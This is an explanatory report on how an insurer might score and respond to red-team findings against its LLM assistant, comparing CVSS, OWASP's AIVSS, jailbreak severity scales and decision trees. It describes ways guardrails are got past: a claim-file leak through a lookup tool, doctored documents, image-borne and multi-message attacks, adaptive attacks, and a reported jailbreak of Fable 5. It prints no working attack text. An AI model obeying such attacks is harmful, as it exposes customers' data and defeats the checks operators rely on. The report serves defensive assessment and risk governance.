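The harm from one successful attack depends on how many people it affects, whether the insurer can undo it, and who suffers. A wrongly issued refund of £140 costs the insurer money that it may recover, while a leak harms a customer who took no part in the conversation. Multiplying harm by frequency gives the same total for one attack that exposes 10,000 files as for 10,000 attacks that expose one file each, but the insurer might notice the separate attacks and stop them after the first few. It is therefore better to record the success rate and the harm separately, even if the report also combines them into one rating.

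### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard severity score for software flaws, and runs from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions and a calculator turns the answers into a score. In version 4.0, some questions are about the attack: whether it works over the internet, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs and whether another person has to do something. The others are about the damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether the data are correct) and availability (whether the system still works). The assessor answers the questions about damage once for the system under attack and again for any other systems the attack affects.

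For the leak through the lookup tool, the assessor would record that the attack works over the internet, needs only an ordinary customer account, and exposes confidential data without changing anything. If this gives a score of 7.1, the finding is rated High. Scores below 4.0 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 or above are Critical.

CVSS does not measure how often an attack works. It rates complexity only as low or high, so a leak that succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts could get the same score as one that succeeds once in 1,000. This matters less for ordinary software, where the same steps usually produce the same result. With an LLM, the success rate can also change when the supplier updates the model, even if the insurer's own software hasn't changed.

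The damage questions also fit some LLM failures poorly. An insulting answer that exposes no data and changes no records would score 0, although the insurer might care about it a great deal. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) adds that CVSS doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how much the affected system matters to the business. That criticism applies to the base score, the version most organisations use.

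### How AIVSS adds the agent's powers

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the AI agent can do. Version 0.8 dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*) and was still current when Resilient Cyber covered it in July.

OWASP illustrates the idea with a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but it could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

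The assessor scores ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows example scores for the claim-file leak in the insurer's assistant.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems | 1: opens files without approval |
| Tools | It has no tools, or can only read | It has broad, powerful tools | 0.5: a short list, but one tool issues refunds |
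| Language | Only structured inputs control it | Ordinary language directly drives its tools | 1: a customer's message can trigger a lookup |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad information about its surroundings drives its decisions | 0.5: uses the policy and claim in question |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely and guardrails are weak | 1: the same attack worked in 7 of 10 attempts |
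| Opacity | Logs fully explain its actions | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5: logs show tool calls but not the model's reasons |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers things between sessions | 0.5: remembers the current conversation |
| Identity | It has one fixed identity | It can take on other roles or permissions | 0: one fixed service account |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It coordinates with many other agents | 0: works alone |
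| Self-modification | Its set-up is fixed | It can change its tools or run code it has written | 0: fixed set-up |

The total is 5.0 out of 10. It goes into a formula for the uplift, which OWASP names the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the maximum score of 10 minus the CVSS score, and the agent's powers add part of that difference to the score. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two values close together because an attack written in ordinary language takes little effort to reuse. A confirmed red-team finding comes with a working attack, so its multiplier should be at least 0.97.

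The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The assessor multiplies by this factor last and rounds the result to one decimal place.

In OWASP's worked example of tool misuse, an attacker sends malicious instructions to an agent that anyone on the internet can reach. The agent has access to the company's internal programming tools and uses them to infect other systems. The CVSS score is 9.4. The agent scores 1 on every factor except persistence and self-modification, which score 0.5 each, for a total of 9.0. The uplift is therefore (10 − 9.4) × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52, and OWASP's final score is 9.9. OWASP works out only the case with no mitigation, but its formula also gives the other two:

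| | OWASP's tool-misuse example | Insurer's claim-file leak |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| Factor sum | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| AARS | 0.52 | 1.41 |
| AIVSS, no or weak mitigation | 9.9 (Critical) | 8.5 (High) |
| AIVSS, partial mitigation | 8.2 (High) | 7.1 (High) |
| AIVSS, strong mitigation | 6.6 (Medium) | 5.7 (Medium) |

The AIVSS formula does not include the attack success rate. The non-determinism factor comes closest, but it measures how much the agent's behaviour varies. An attack that works in 7 of 10 attempts and one that works in 1 of 1,000 could both score 1 on this factor. Anyone who uses AIVSS therefore needs to report the number of successes and attempts next to the score.

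### The assessor's opinion of the guardrail

The mitigation factor affects the score more than anything else in the formula. If the assessor rates the defences as strong, even a flaw with the maximum score of 10 falls to 6.7, which is below the 7.0 needed for High. Every High or Critical finding therefore becomes Medium. With partial mitigation, the maximum is 8.3, so nothing can be Critical.

This gives developers a strong incentive to rate their own guardrails as strong. The testers obtained the claim file with all the defences that the insurer's developers might cite switched on: a system prompt that forbids the assistant to reveal other customers' details, an input filter that reads every message and an output filter that checks every reply. OWASP sets the factor at 1.00 by default and reserves 0.67 for defences that have been validated and work consistently under real conditions. A guardrail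 that an attack has just got past can hardly meet that standard for the same attack, so the assessor should leave the factor at 1.00 until a retest justifies changing it.

OWASP chose 0.67 as the minimum because it judges that no mitigation can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It describes the figure as a provisional consensus among the designers, which it will revise as organisations report how well their mitigations work. For some repairs, the minimum is clearly too high. If the lookup tool can no longer open a stranger's file, this route to the leak is gone, yet the formula would still rate the finding 5.7. It makes more sense to close the finding after a successful retest than to leave it on the list as Medium.

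Small disagreements about the ten factors can also change the band. With partial mitigation, the insurer's leak scores 7.1, just inside High. If another assessor judged the logs good enough to score opacity as 0 instead of 0.5, the leak would score 6.9, which is Medium. Two people should therefore score the most important findings separately and discuss any differences before they see the resulting bands.

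### What the scores can't support

OWASP warns against averaging scores across findings. The scores are ordinal, which means they rank findings but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. If the insurer had one finding at 9.5 and nine at 2.0, the average would be 2.75, and a manager who saw only that figure would think the assistant was well protected.

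For the same reason, OWASP advises treating all scores within a band as equal, so 9.4 and 9.7 have the same priority, while 6.8 and 7.2 don't. This is sensible, but it is hard to see why a difference of 0.4 should matter only when it crosses a band boundary. The formula also adds and multiplies scores as if the distances between them were meaningful. It gives all ten factors equal weight, although another table in OWASP's document lists the most important factors for each kind of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse.

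The formula also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. OWASP worked through ten examples, one for each of its main risks. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands, whereas after the uplift seven are Critical and three are High. High scores are expected here because OWASP chose these risks for being serious. But if an organisation's own findings bunched together like this, and it followed the advice to ignore differences within a band, the scores would be little help in deciding what to repair first.

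### When the agent's powers drive the score

The uplift is largest when the CVSS score is low. In OWASP's most extreme example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant, which starts giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5 and raise the final score to 7.1. OWASP takes this pattern as a sign that the main problem is how the company has deployed the agent. It advises constraining the deployment, for instance by giving the agent fewer tools or less memory, rather than focusing on the underlying flaw.

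If the assistant had no memory between sessions and couldn't update its own goals, the factors in the formula would add up to 5.0 and the score would fall to 5.9, which is Medium.

OWASP also states that patching the flaw without constraining the agent will barely reduce the score. That is true, but partly because of how OWASP built the formula. If a patch brought the CVSS score down to 0, the formula would still give this assistant 6.3. The insurer's off-topic poem, with a CVSS score of 0 and a factor sum of 5.0, would score 4.9 and count as Medium. A patch that fully removes a flaw removes the risk from that flaw, whatever else the agent can do. Constraining the agent is still useful for flaws that nobody can fully patch, such as prompt injection.

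For the claim-file leak, 7.1 of the 8.5 points come from the CVSS score. The insurer's engineers should start by adding the missing ownership check, although limiting what the assistant can do would also reduce the harm from attacks not yet found.

### Scales for jailbreaks

AIVSS rates a flaw in a particular application. AI developers also need to compare jailbreaks of the models themselves, which many companies may use in different ways. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for this. It grades a jailbreak on the capabilities it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026).

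Anthropic had published a draft of its own in July, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which covers similar ground but only for hacking. It was meant to give AI developers and governments a consistent way to discuss how dangerous a jailbreak is. The assessor scores four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak that helps experts scores higher than one that helps only beginners.
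- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and the level is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if no repair is likely soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another, but they can't lower it. The rule against lowering it helps prevent the problem with the AIVSS mitigation factor, where a favourable opinion of the defences can take a finding down two bands.

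Anthropic's examples show that the level can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have had a high capability gain. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same result would give an attacker nothing new and would be rated CJS-0.

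The scale would be no use for ranking the insurer's findings. A jailbreak that only obtained a claim file wouldn't make an attacker any better at hacking, so it would have no capability gain and would rate CJS-0, if it counted at all. The same technique might rate much higher if it also worked on the bare model and made it write malicious software. The insurer and its supplier could then give one jailbreak very different ratings and both be right. Resilient Cyber argues that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is a different kind of risk from using the same jailbreak on an agent that controls a company's live systems, and that any jailbreak scale should take account of the data the model can reach and the actions it can take.

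Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a severity scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates, and suggests that OWASP would be a better choice to maintain it. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the AIVSS project and acknowledges being biased, but FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, has had a similar problem. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

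### Decision trees

A decision tree replaces the score with a few questions whose answers lead to a priority. The best-known decision-tree method in computer security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It lets different organisations use different trees, because a software supplier and a hospital may have good reasons to treat the same flaw differently.

In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritise repairs by four facts: whether the public can reach the affected system, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them. According to the security company Securin, the method is a modified form of SSVC. If all four answers are the worst possible, the agency must repair the flaw within three days and check whether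 someone has already broken in. Otherwise it has 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade. Agencies must start meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026.

The insurer could answer the same questions about its claim-file leak. Anyone with a customer account can reach the assistant. The claims database's log should show whether anyone outside the test has opened a stranger's file. An attacker could write a program to request one claim number after another. The last question fits less well, because the attacker reads files but doesn't gain control of the system. "Partial control" could mean one claim file or the whole database, so the insurer would do better to ask how many customers one attack could affect. It could also ask whether the attack worked at least once in, say, 100 attempts, which would account for the success rate without requiring an exact figure.

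A decision tree makes the reasons for a priority easy to see and dispute. But it needs accurate answers, and some people may give whichever answer leads to the least work. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* wondered who would make sure agencies really assessed risk instead of ticking boxes.

### Numbers or plain words

The main argument for numerical scores is that they give different organisations a common way to describe severity. A company with 40 AI applications and thousands of findings can sort the findings in seconds, and a supplier and its customer can see where they disagree if both publish the answers behind their scores. Scores also make it harder for a persuasive presenter to get a finding accepted without scrutiny.

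The main argument against severity scores such as CVSS is that people use them as if they measured risk. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing them at random. Security teams responded by adding other information, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a known software flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS can give organisations the same protection as a CVSS-based approach with about an eighth of the repair work.

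That improvement depended on years of records of attacks on catalogued flaws in widely used software. The insurer's lookup tool exists in only one company and isn't in any catalogue, so EPSS can't score it. The closest substitute is the success rate from the insurer's test, together with the attacks in its logs.

OWASP is working on an SSVC method for AI agents to accompany AIVSS, so that an organisation can use the AIVSS score to describe a flaw and the SSVC decision tree to set its priority.

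With a few dozen findings in one application, the insurer probably needs neither. It can define four bands by what one success does:

| Band | What one successful attack does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Exposes many customers' data, or causes large losses before anyone can step in | A reply that lists hundreds of claims |
| High | Exposes another customer's data, or takes money that the insurer may not recover | The leak through the lookup tool |
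| Medium | Passes a guardrail that protects data or money, but does no direct harm | The assistant fetches a stranger's file but reveals nothing from it |
| Low | Breaks a rule without affecting anyone's data or money | An off-topic poem |

These bands are less precise than a score, and people will still disagree about borderline cases, but they will be debating the effects on customers and money rather than small numerical differences. The success rate helps to order findings within a band. Following Anthropic's rule, the insurer could move a finding up a band if the attack has a high success rate or is easily automated, but never move one down because of a low rate. Otherwise, a leak that worked once in 100 attempts might be rated below the poem.

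The testers can now write the severity entry for the lookup tool finding: "High. One successful attack gives a stranger another customer's name, address and payments. The attack worked in 7 of 10 attempts, and anyone with an account and a claim number could try it." If a customer or regulator asks for an AIVSS score, the testers can add 8.5 with the CVSS score, the ten factor scores and both multipliers, so that anyone who disagrees with one of these inputs can recalculate the score.

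## Deciding whether the present guardrails are enough

Suppose the insurer's staff have read all 200 conversations. They confirm 15 of the 24 counted successes and find one leak that the judge missed, so the assistant leaked another customer's data on 16 goals, or 8%. Before the test, the insurer had set a limit of 5% and agreed to repair the application if anyone confirmed even one leak of a claim file. The application therefore needs repair, and the insurer still has to choose what kind and decide what customers may use in the meantime.

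### Questions that point to a decision

| Question | Accept the risk or adjust the guardrail if | Add a stronger defence if | The insurer's claim files |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm does one success do, and can anyone undo it? | The harm is small or reversible | The harm is serious or permanent | A stranger reads a customer's name, address and payments |
| How high could the success rate be, at the number of attempts an attacker can afford? | The upper end of the range is below the limit | The upper end is above the limit | Up to 12.6% for one attempt, against a limit of 5% |
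| How many wordings get through? | One, or a few close variants | Many unrelated ones | Family enquiries and doctored documents both work |
| Did the guardrail receive what it needed to judge? | Yes, but it reached the wrong verdict | No | No: the filters don't know who is logged in |
| Has an earlier fix of the same kind failed on new attacks? | No | Yes | Yes: the input filter stopped most typed attacks but no document attacks |
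| How many honest customers would a stricter guardrail block? | Few, or each block costs little | Many, at a high cost | 999 a day, in the example below |

A single answer can justify a stronger defence, even if the others don't. The possible harm may be serious and permanent, or a guardrail may lack information that no change to its wording or sensitivity will supply. If engineers can't add the stronger defence before customers are exposed, the insurer should restrict the application until they can. If the restricted version isn't worth running, the insurer should withhold the application.

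The insurer can rely on learning from its mistakes only if they can be reversed. It could wait for a few wrongful refunds before adjusting a filter, but not for a few leaks, because a leak can't be undone.

The insurer should compare its limit on the success rate with the upper end of the confidence interval. With 16 leaks in 200 goals, the interval is 5.0% to 12.6%, so the true rate might be just above the limit or more than double it. Using the observed rate instead would reward small tests. A team that tried 20 goals and found no leaks would report 0%, although the true rate could be as high as 14%.

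Repeated attempts raise the rate, so the insurer should estimate how many attempts someone could make before its staff noticed, test that many, and set a limit for it too.

To find out whether a failure depends on the attack's wording, the testers can write, say, 20 new versions of the successful attack. If one gets through, a small adjustment may be enough. If 14 do, the guardrail doesn't detect this kind of attack, and adding a rule against each successful version wouldn't stop the next one.

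A guardrail that never receives an attack needs a different remedy from one that receives it and misclassifies it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only filters blocked none of 100 harmful requests delivered as images, because the images never reached them. They also blocked none of the harmless images, and they worked normally on typed text. A filter that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests. If the plumber sends his report as a scan, the insurer's text filters may have the same gap.

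Long conversations can also hide an attack. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 guardrail configurations on a small Llama model. One multi-message attack succeeded on 91% of goals with no guardrail and on 64% to 97% with a guardrail, depending on the configuration. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) attributes this kind of weakness to intent that emerges gradually, so that no single message or reply reveals the attack. The model and guardrails in the test are old, but the insurer should still check whether its own filters process only one message at a time.

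If the insurer has already reworded its instructions twice and new attacks got through both times, a third rewording is unlikely to fix the problem. VentureBeat describes an October 2025 study of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

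### Honest customers and the 1% error

Suppose a supplier offers the insurer a filter that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate conversations. On an ordinary day, it would stop 90 of the 100 attacks and block 999 of the 99,900 legitimate conversations. Only about 8% of the conversations it blocked (90 of 1,089) would be attacks.

Honest conversations outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many more false blocks than correct ones. This is called the base-rate problem, and it doesn't necessarily mean the filter is faulty. A sales presentation based on a test of the same filter with 500 attacks and 500 honest conversations would have shown 450 correct blocks and 5 false ones.

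Most of the blocked attacks would also have failed without the filter. With a success rate of 8%, the 90 attacks would have caused 90 × 0.08 = 7.2 leaks. The insurer would therefore accept 999 false blocks a day to prevent 7.2 leaks, which is worthwhile if

cost of one leak / cost of one false block > 999 / 7.2 ≈ 139

The break-even ratio is (f × N) / (t × A × r). Here f is the false-block rate, N is the number of legitimate conversations, t is the share of attacks the new filter stops, A is the number of attacks, and r is the attack success rate without the new filter.

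If a false block costs £5, perhaps because a member of staff has to take the customer's call, the filter pays for itself when a leak costs more than about £694. A leak probably costs more than that, because the insurer has to investigate it, tell the customer and deal with any complaint. The customer's own loss also belongs in the calculation, even if the insurer never has to pay for it.

The ratio of 139 is a rough estimate. It ranges from about 90 to 220 across the confidence interval for the success rate. It also depends on the number of attacks, and the insurer knows only about those it has noticed. If there were only 10 attacks a day, the ratio would be about 1,390.

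The calculation also assumes that the new filter stops successful attacks as often as unsuccessful ones. This often overestimates the filter, because successful attacks have already got past the existing filters. If the new filter stopped 90% of all attacks but only half of the successful ones, it would prevent 4 leaks a day and the ratio would rise to 250. The insurer can check the assumption by running the filter on its 16 confirmed leaks.

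### How often real filters block harmless text

Published false-block rates vary widely with the filter and the text it checks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often Anthropic's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged real traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. *HE-Guardrail* includes results for Meta's open filter Llama Guard on 1,805 harmless prompts. *PGuard* (2026) reports results for several versions of a new filter on real harmless messages. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) combines benchmarks that include deliberately difficult harmless text.

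| Filter | Share blocked or flagged | Same share of the insurer's 99,900 honest conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons filters, new version | 0.05% of all traffic | 50 |
| Anthropic's weapons filters, earlier version | 0.38% of all traffic | 380 |
| Llama Guard | 1.83% of harmless prompts | 1,830 |
| PGuard | 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless messages | 3,700 to 5,000 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 26.8% of harmless benchmark texts | 26,800 |

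The assumed 1% is well within this range, but the insurer shouldn't expect to match Anthropic's 0.05%, because honest customers ask about a relative's claim more often than ordinary conversations resemble a request for help with a nerve agent.

PGuard's rate is per message, but one blocked message can ruin a conversation. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of messages at random will interrupt about 5% of five-message conversations.

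A low false-block rate can also mean that a filter hardly blocks anything. Two other filters in the *HE-Guardrail* comparison blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless prompts, which the paper attributes to more permissive rules. HiveTraceGuard-Pro showed the same trade-off during training. Over six rounds of additional data and one change of training objective, it repeatedly either caught more disguised attacks but blocked more disguised harmless requests, or blocked fewer of those requests but missed more attacks. A buyer should therefore ask for both the false-block rate and the attack-detection rate at the same setting.

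Filters that read documents and tool results can behave very differently from those that read customers' messages. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 prompt-injection detectors on harmless results that software tools had returned to AI agents, some of them in simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. The detectors flagged anywhere from none to more than 90% of these results. One detector gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change.

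Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 66.9% of the customer-service results. An agent usually needs several results to finish a task, so the detector would have stopped 80.3% of the tasks. A Horizon-Labs detector trained on the kind of text agents read would have stopped 1.6%. When Liu set the Horizon-Labs detector's threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless results, it also caught every injection in the customer-service test.

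These were simulations with fixed attacks, so the detection rates would probably be lower against an attacker who knew the filter. The false-alarm rates don't depend on the attacker. Liu recommends measuring them on the agent's own tool results and counting the tasks that would fail. The insurer could do this by running a detector over a week of genuine claim lookups without letting it block any.

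### Small refunds and catastrophic misuse

The break-even ratio stays the same if all 100 daily attacks seek a £10 goodwill refund and succeed 8% of the time, a rate nobody has tested. The filter would prevent 7.2 wrongful refunds, worth £72 a day. The 999 false blocks would cost £4,995 at £5 each. The insurer would lose much less by paying the refunds, unless word spread and attacks rose to about 7,000 a day.

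It could also run the filter only on conversations that request a refund. If 2,000 of these are honest, the filter would wrongly block 20 customers a day, at a cost of £100. For £10 refunds, that is still slightly more than the filter saves. For £140 refunds, the filter saves £1,008 and is clearly worth having. About 82% of the same filter's blocks would now be right, because it would check fewer honest conversations.

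At the other extreme, one successful attack may be so harmful that a developer chooses to block nearly everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and that misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August 2026, a new version of the filter reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%, but it still blocked professional work in areas such as virology.

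Such broad blocking can noticeably reduce a model's performance. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards cut its score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th.

Anthropic made each false block less disruptive by sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The insurer could similarly pass flagged customers to its staff, but 999 conversations of six minutes each would take staff about 100 hours a day.

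### When attackers adapt

The filter stopped 90% of the attacks in a test set, but real attackers can see which messages fail and change them. If the filter eventually stopped only 30% of attacks, it would prevent 2.4 leaks a day while still blocking 999 honest customers, and the break-even ratio would rise from 139 to 416. A filter that was worth buying at first may therefore stop being worth running as attackers adapt.

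Attackers can try again even if they learn nothing from failed attempts. With the filter in place, one attempt succeeds 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of the time. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak rises to 7.7%, almost the same as for a single attempt without the filter. Ten unfiltered attempts would have a 57% chance, so the filter reduces the risk by about 86%, slightly less than the 90% reduction for a single attempt.

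These calculations favour defences that work without having to recognise an attack. For example, if the lookup tool can't open someone else's file, an attacker can't make it do so by rewording the request.

### Whether one success is enough

Some people would decide by comparing attack success rates with thresholds. They point out that no known defence stops every attack, so requiring that no attack succeed would keep almost every application offline. Others argue that when the harm is severe, one successful attack is enough to call for stronger defences, because an attacker who finds a working method can repeat it or share it.

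In June 2026 this disagreement affected everyone who used Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

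Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be a reason to recall a model. The company expected that applying this standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It also considered the harm slight, because other publicly available models could find the same flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

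This account comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest in a quick return. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. But the two sides may have disagreed less about the principle than it seems. Under the severity scale Anthropic drafted in July, a single output can justify a response if it is harmful enough, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The main dispute was whether this output had given anyone a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere.

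The same question is useful for the insurer. A stranger can't normally get a customer's claim file from a public source, so the insurer can't use Anthropic's defence that the information was already available. One confirmed leak requires a repair. A rate is more useful for deciding how urgently to act on lesser failures and whether a filter is worth its false blocks.

### A limited pilot and a paused release

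Anthropic's browser agent, a Chrome extension, is a good example of a restricted launch. It can read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for its user, so a malicious page could use a prompt injection to make it delete files or send private data to a stranger.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports results for 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, they cut it from 35.7% to zero. If the 123 cases were independent, the 11.2% could reflect a true rate as high as 18%, but they cover only 29 scenarios, so the real uncertainty is larger.

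In August 2025 Anthropic offered the extension to only 1,000 paying users. The company blocked financial, adult and piracy sites, sought testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or sensitive, and advised them to avoid sites with sensitive information. By default, the agent asked for permission before high-risk actions such as purchases. The 11.2% figure came from an optional mode in which the agent acted with less supervision, so it probably overstated the risk to someone who kept the default and read the permission requests.

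Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be wise to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. Anthropic also considered the rate too high for general release, but thought it could learn things from real use that internal tests wouldn't reveal. A pilot exposes fewer people to attacks but doesn't lower the success rate. If each user met one such attack, about 112 attacks would succeed among 1,000 users, and about 112,000 among a million.

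In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all subscribers on its most expensive individual plan and reported significant progress against an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. It opened the extension to its other paid plans in December. But *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that in later tests, stronger attacks from professional testers succeeded 17.6% of the time against the Opus 4.5 model alone and 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards available in November 2025.

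With the 2026 safeguards, none of those attacks succeeded against three newer models, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic then made the extension generally available on paid plans and let it approve its own actions after an automatic check. By then, no attack in the pilot's original test succeeded against the newer models, even without the extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired that test. A team still using it could not have told whether its latest safeguards were better than the previous ones.

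Anthropic has also restricted access to whole models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software.

In November of that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new models until it could improve its misuse filters. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing.

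This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, although Johnson's article treats the two as one. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that existing models remained available. The passage Johnson quotes gives no figure for the standard, so outsiders can't use it to judge how far short the filters fell. An insurer that withholds an application should write down the result that would allow it to launch. Otherwise, the pause may end only because people are tired of waiting.

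### What the insurer should do

The insurer doesn't need to choose one of the five decisions for the whole assistant. It can choose one for each finding.

The insurer needs a stronger defence against the claim-file leak, and the ownership check in the lookup tool should block very few honest customers. The assistant can still answer questions about policies with claim lookup switched off until the retest on 14 December, so the insurer doesn't need to take the whole application off the website.

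The output filter is still on its trial setting and has never blocked an answer. It needs only an adjustment, but the insurer should first check how many legitimate answers the filter would have blocked.

Staff should approve refunds until somebody tests them. The off-topic poem is a risk the insurer can accept.

The insurer can put off buying the supplier's new filter, because the ownership check may prevent nearly all of the 7.2 leaks a day that made the filter look worthwhile. If none of the 200 new attacks in the retest succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 1.5%. The filter would then prevent at most 1.35 leaks a day, and it would be worthwhile only if a leak cost at least 740 times as much as a false block. If the insurer had bought the filter first, it might have kept the filter indefinitely without noticing that the ownership check had removed most of its value.

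### Who should accept the remaining risk

The person who accepts residual risk should have the authority to switch the application off, a budget to repair it, and responsibility for the customers it could harm. For claim files, that is probably the executive in charge of claims. The testers shouldn't accept the risk, because their job is to report what they found without having to defend the launch. The developers shouldn't either, because they would be judging their own work, and neither should a project manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

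Before seeing the red-team results, the insurer should decide which severity bands each level of management may accept, so that nobody can look for a manager more willing to sign off afterwards. A lower-level manager can accept a low-severity risk, such as the application writing a rude poem.

The acceptance should state what was tested, what wasn't, and when it expires. An entry for the lookup tool might read: "None of the 200 attacks on 14 December caused a leak, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. We did not test attacks through scanned documents. The claims director accepts this risk until 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model, the tool or its permissions change, or if anyone confirms a leak." If the director signed only "residual risk: low", the next director could not tell what the previous one had accepted.

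The customers whose files might leak have no say in the decision, which is a good reason to include someone who represents their interests, such as the insurer's data protection officer, and to record any objection. The officer should advise but leave the decision to the executive, because an officer who approved the risk would then have to monitor their own decision.

### Legal duties of operators and developers

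Under the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the insurer is mainly responsible for a leaked claim file. It is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. It must take security measures appropriate to the risk. Before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, it must assess that risk. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before going ahead, even if an executive has signed a form accepting the risk.

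Once the controller becomes aware of a leak, it normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the affected customers if the risk to them is high. The red-team finding is therefore a reason to search the claims database's log straight away for files that real customers opened without permission. Leaving the report unread for a month would also weaken the insurer's case if it later had to show that its security was adequate.

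If the model's supplier processes claim files on the insurer's behalf, it may have duties under the same law, such as keeping the files secure and reporting breaches to the insurer. A contract may let the insurer recover some of its losses from the supplier, but it doesn't make the supplier responsible for the insurer's lookup tool.

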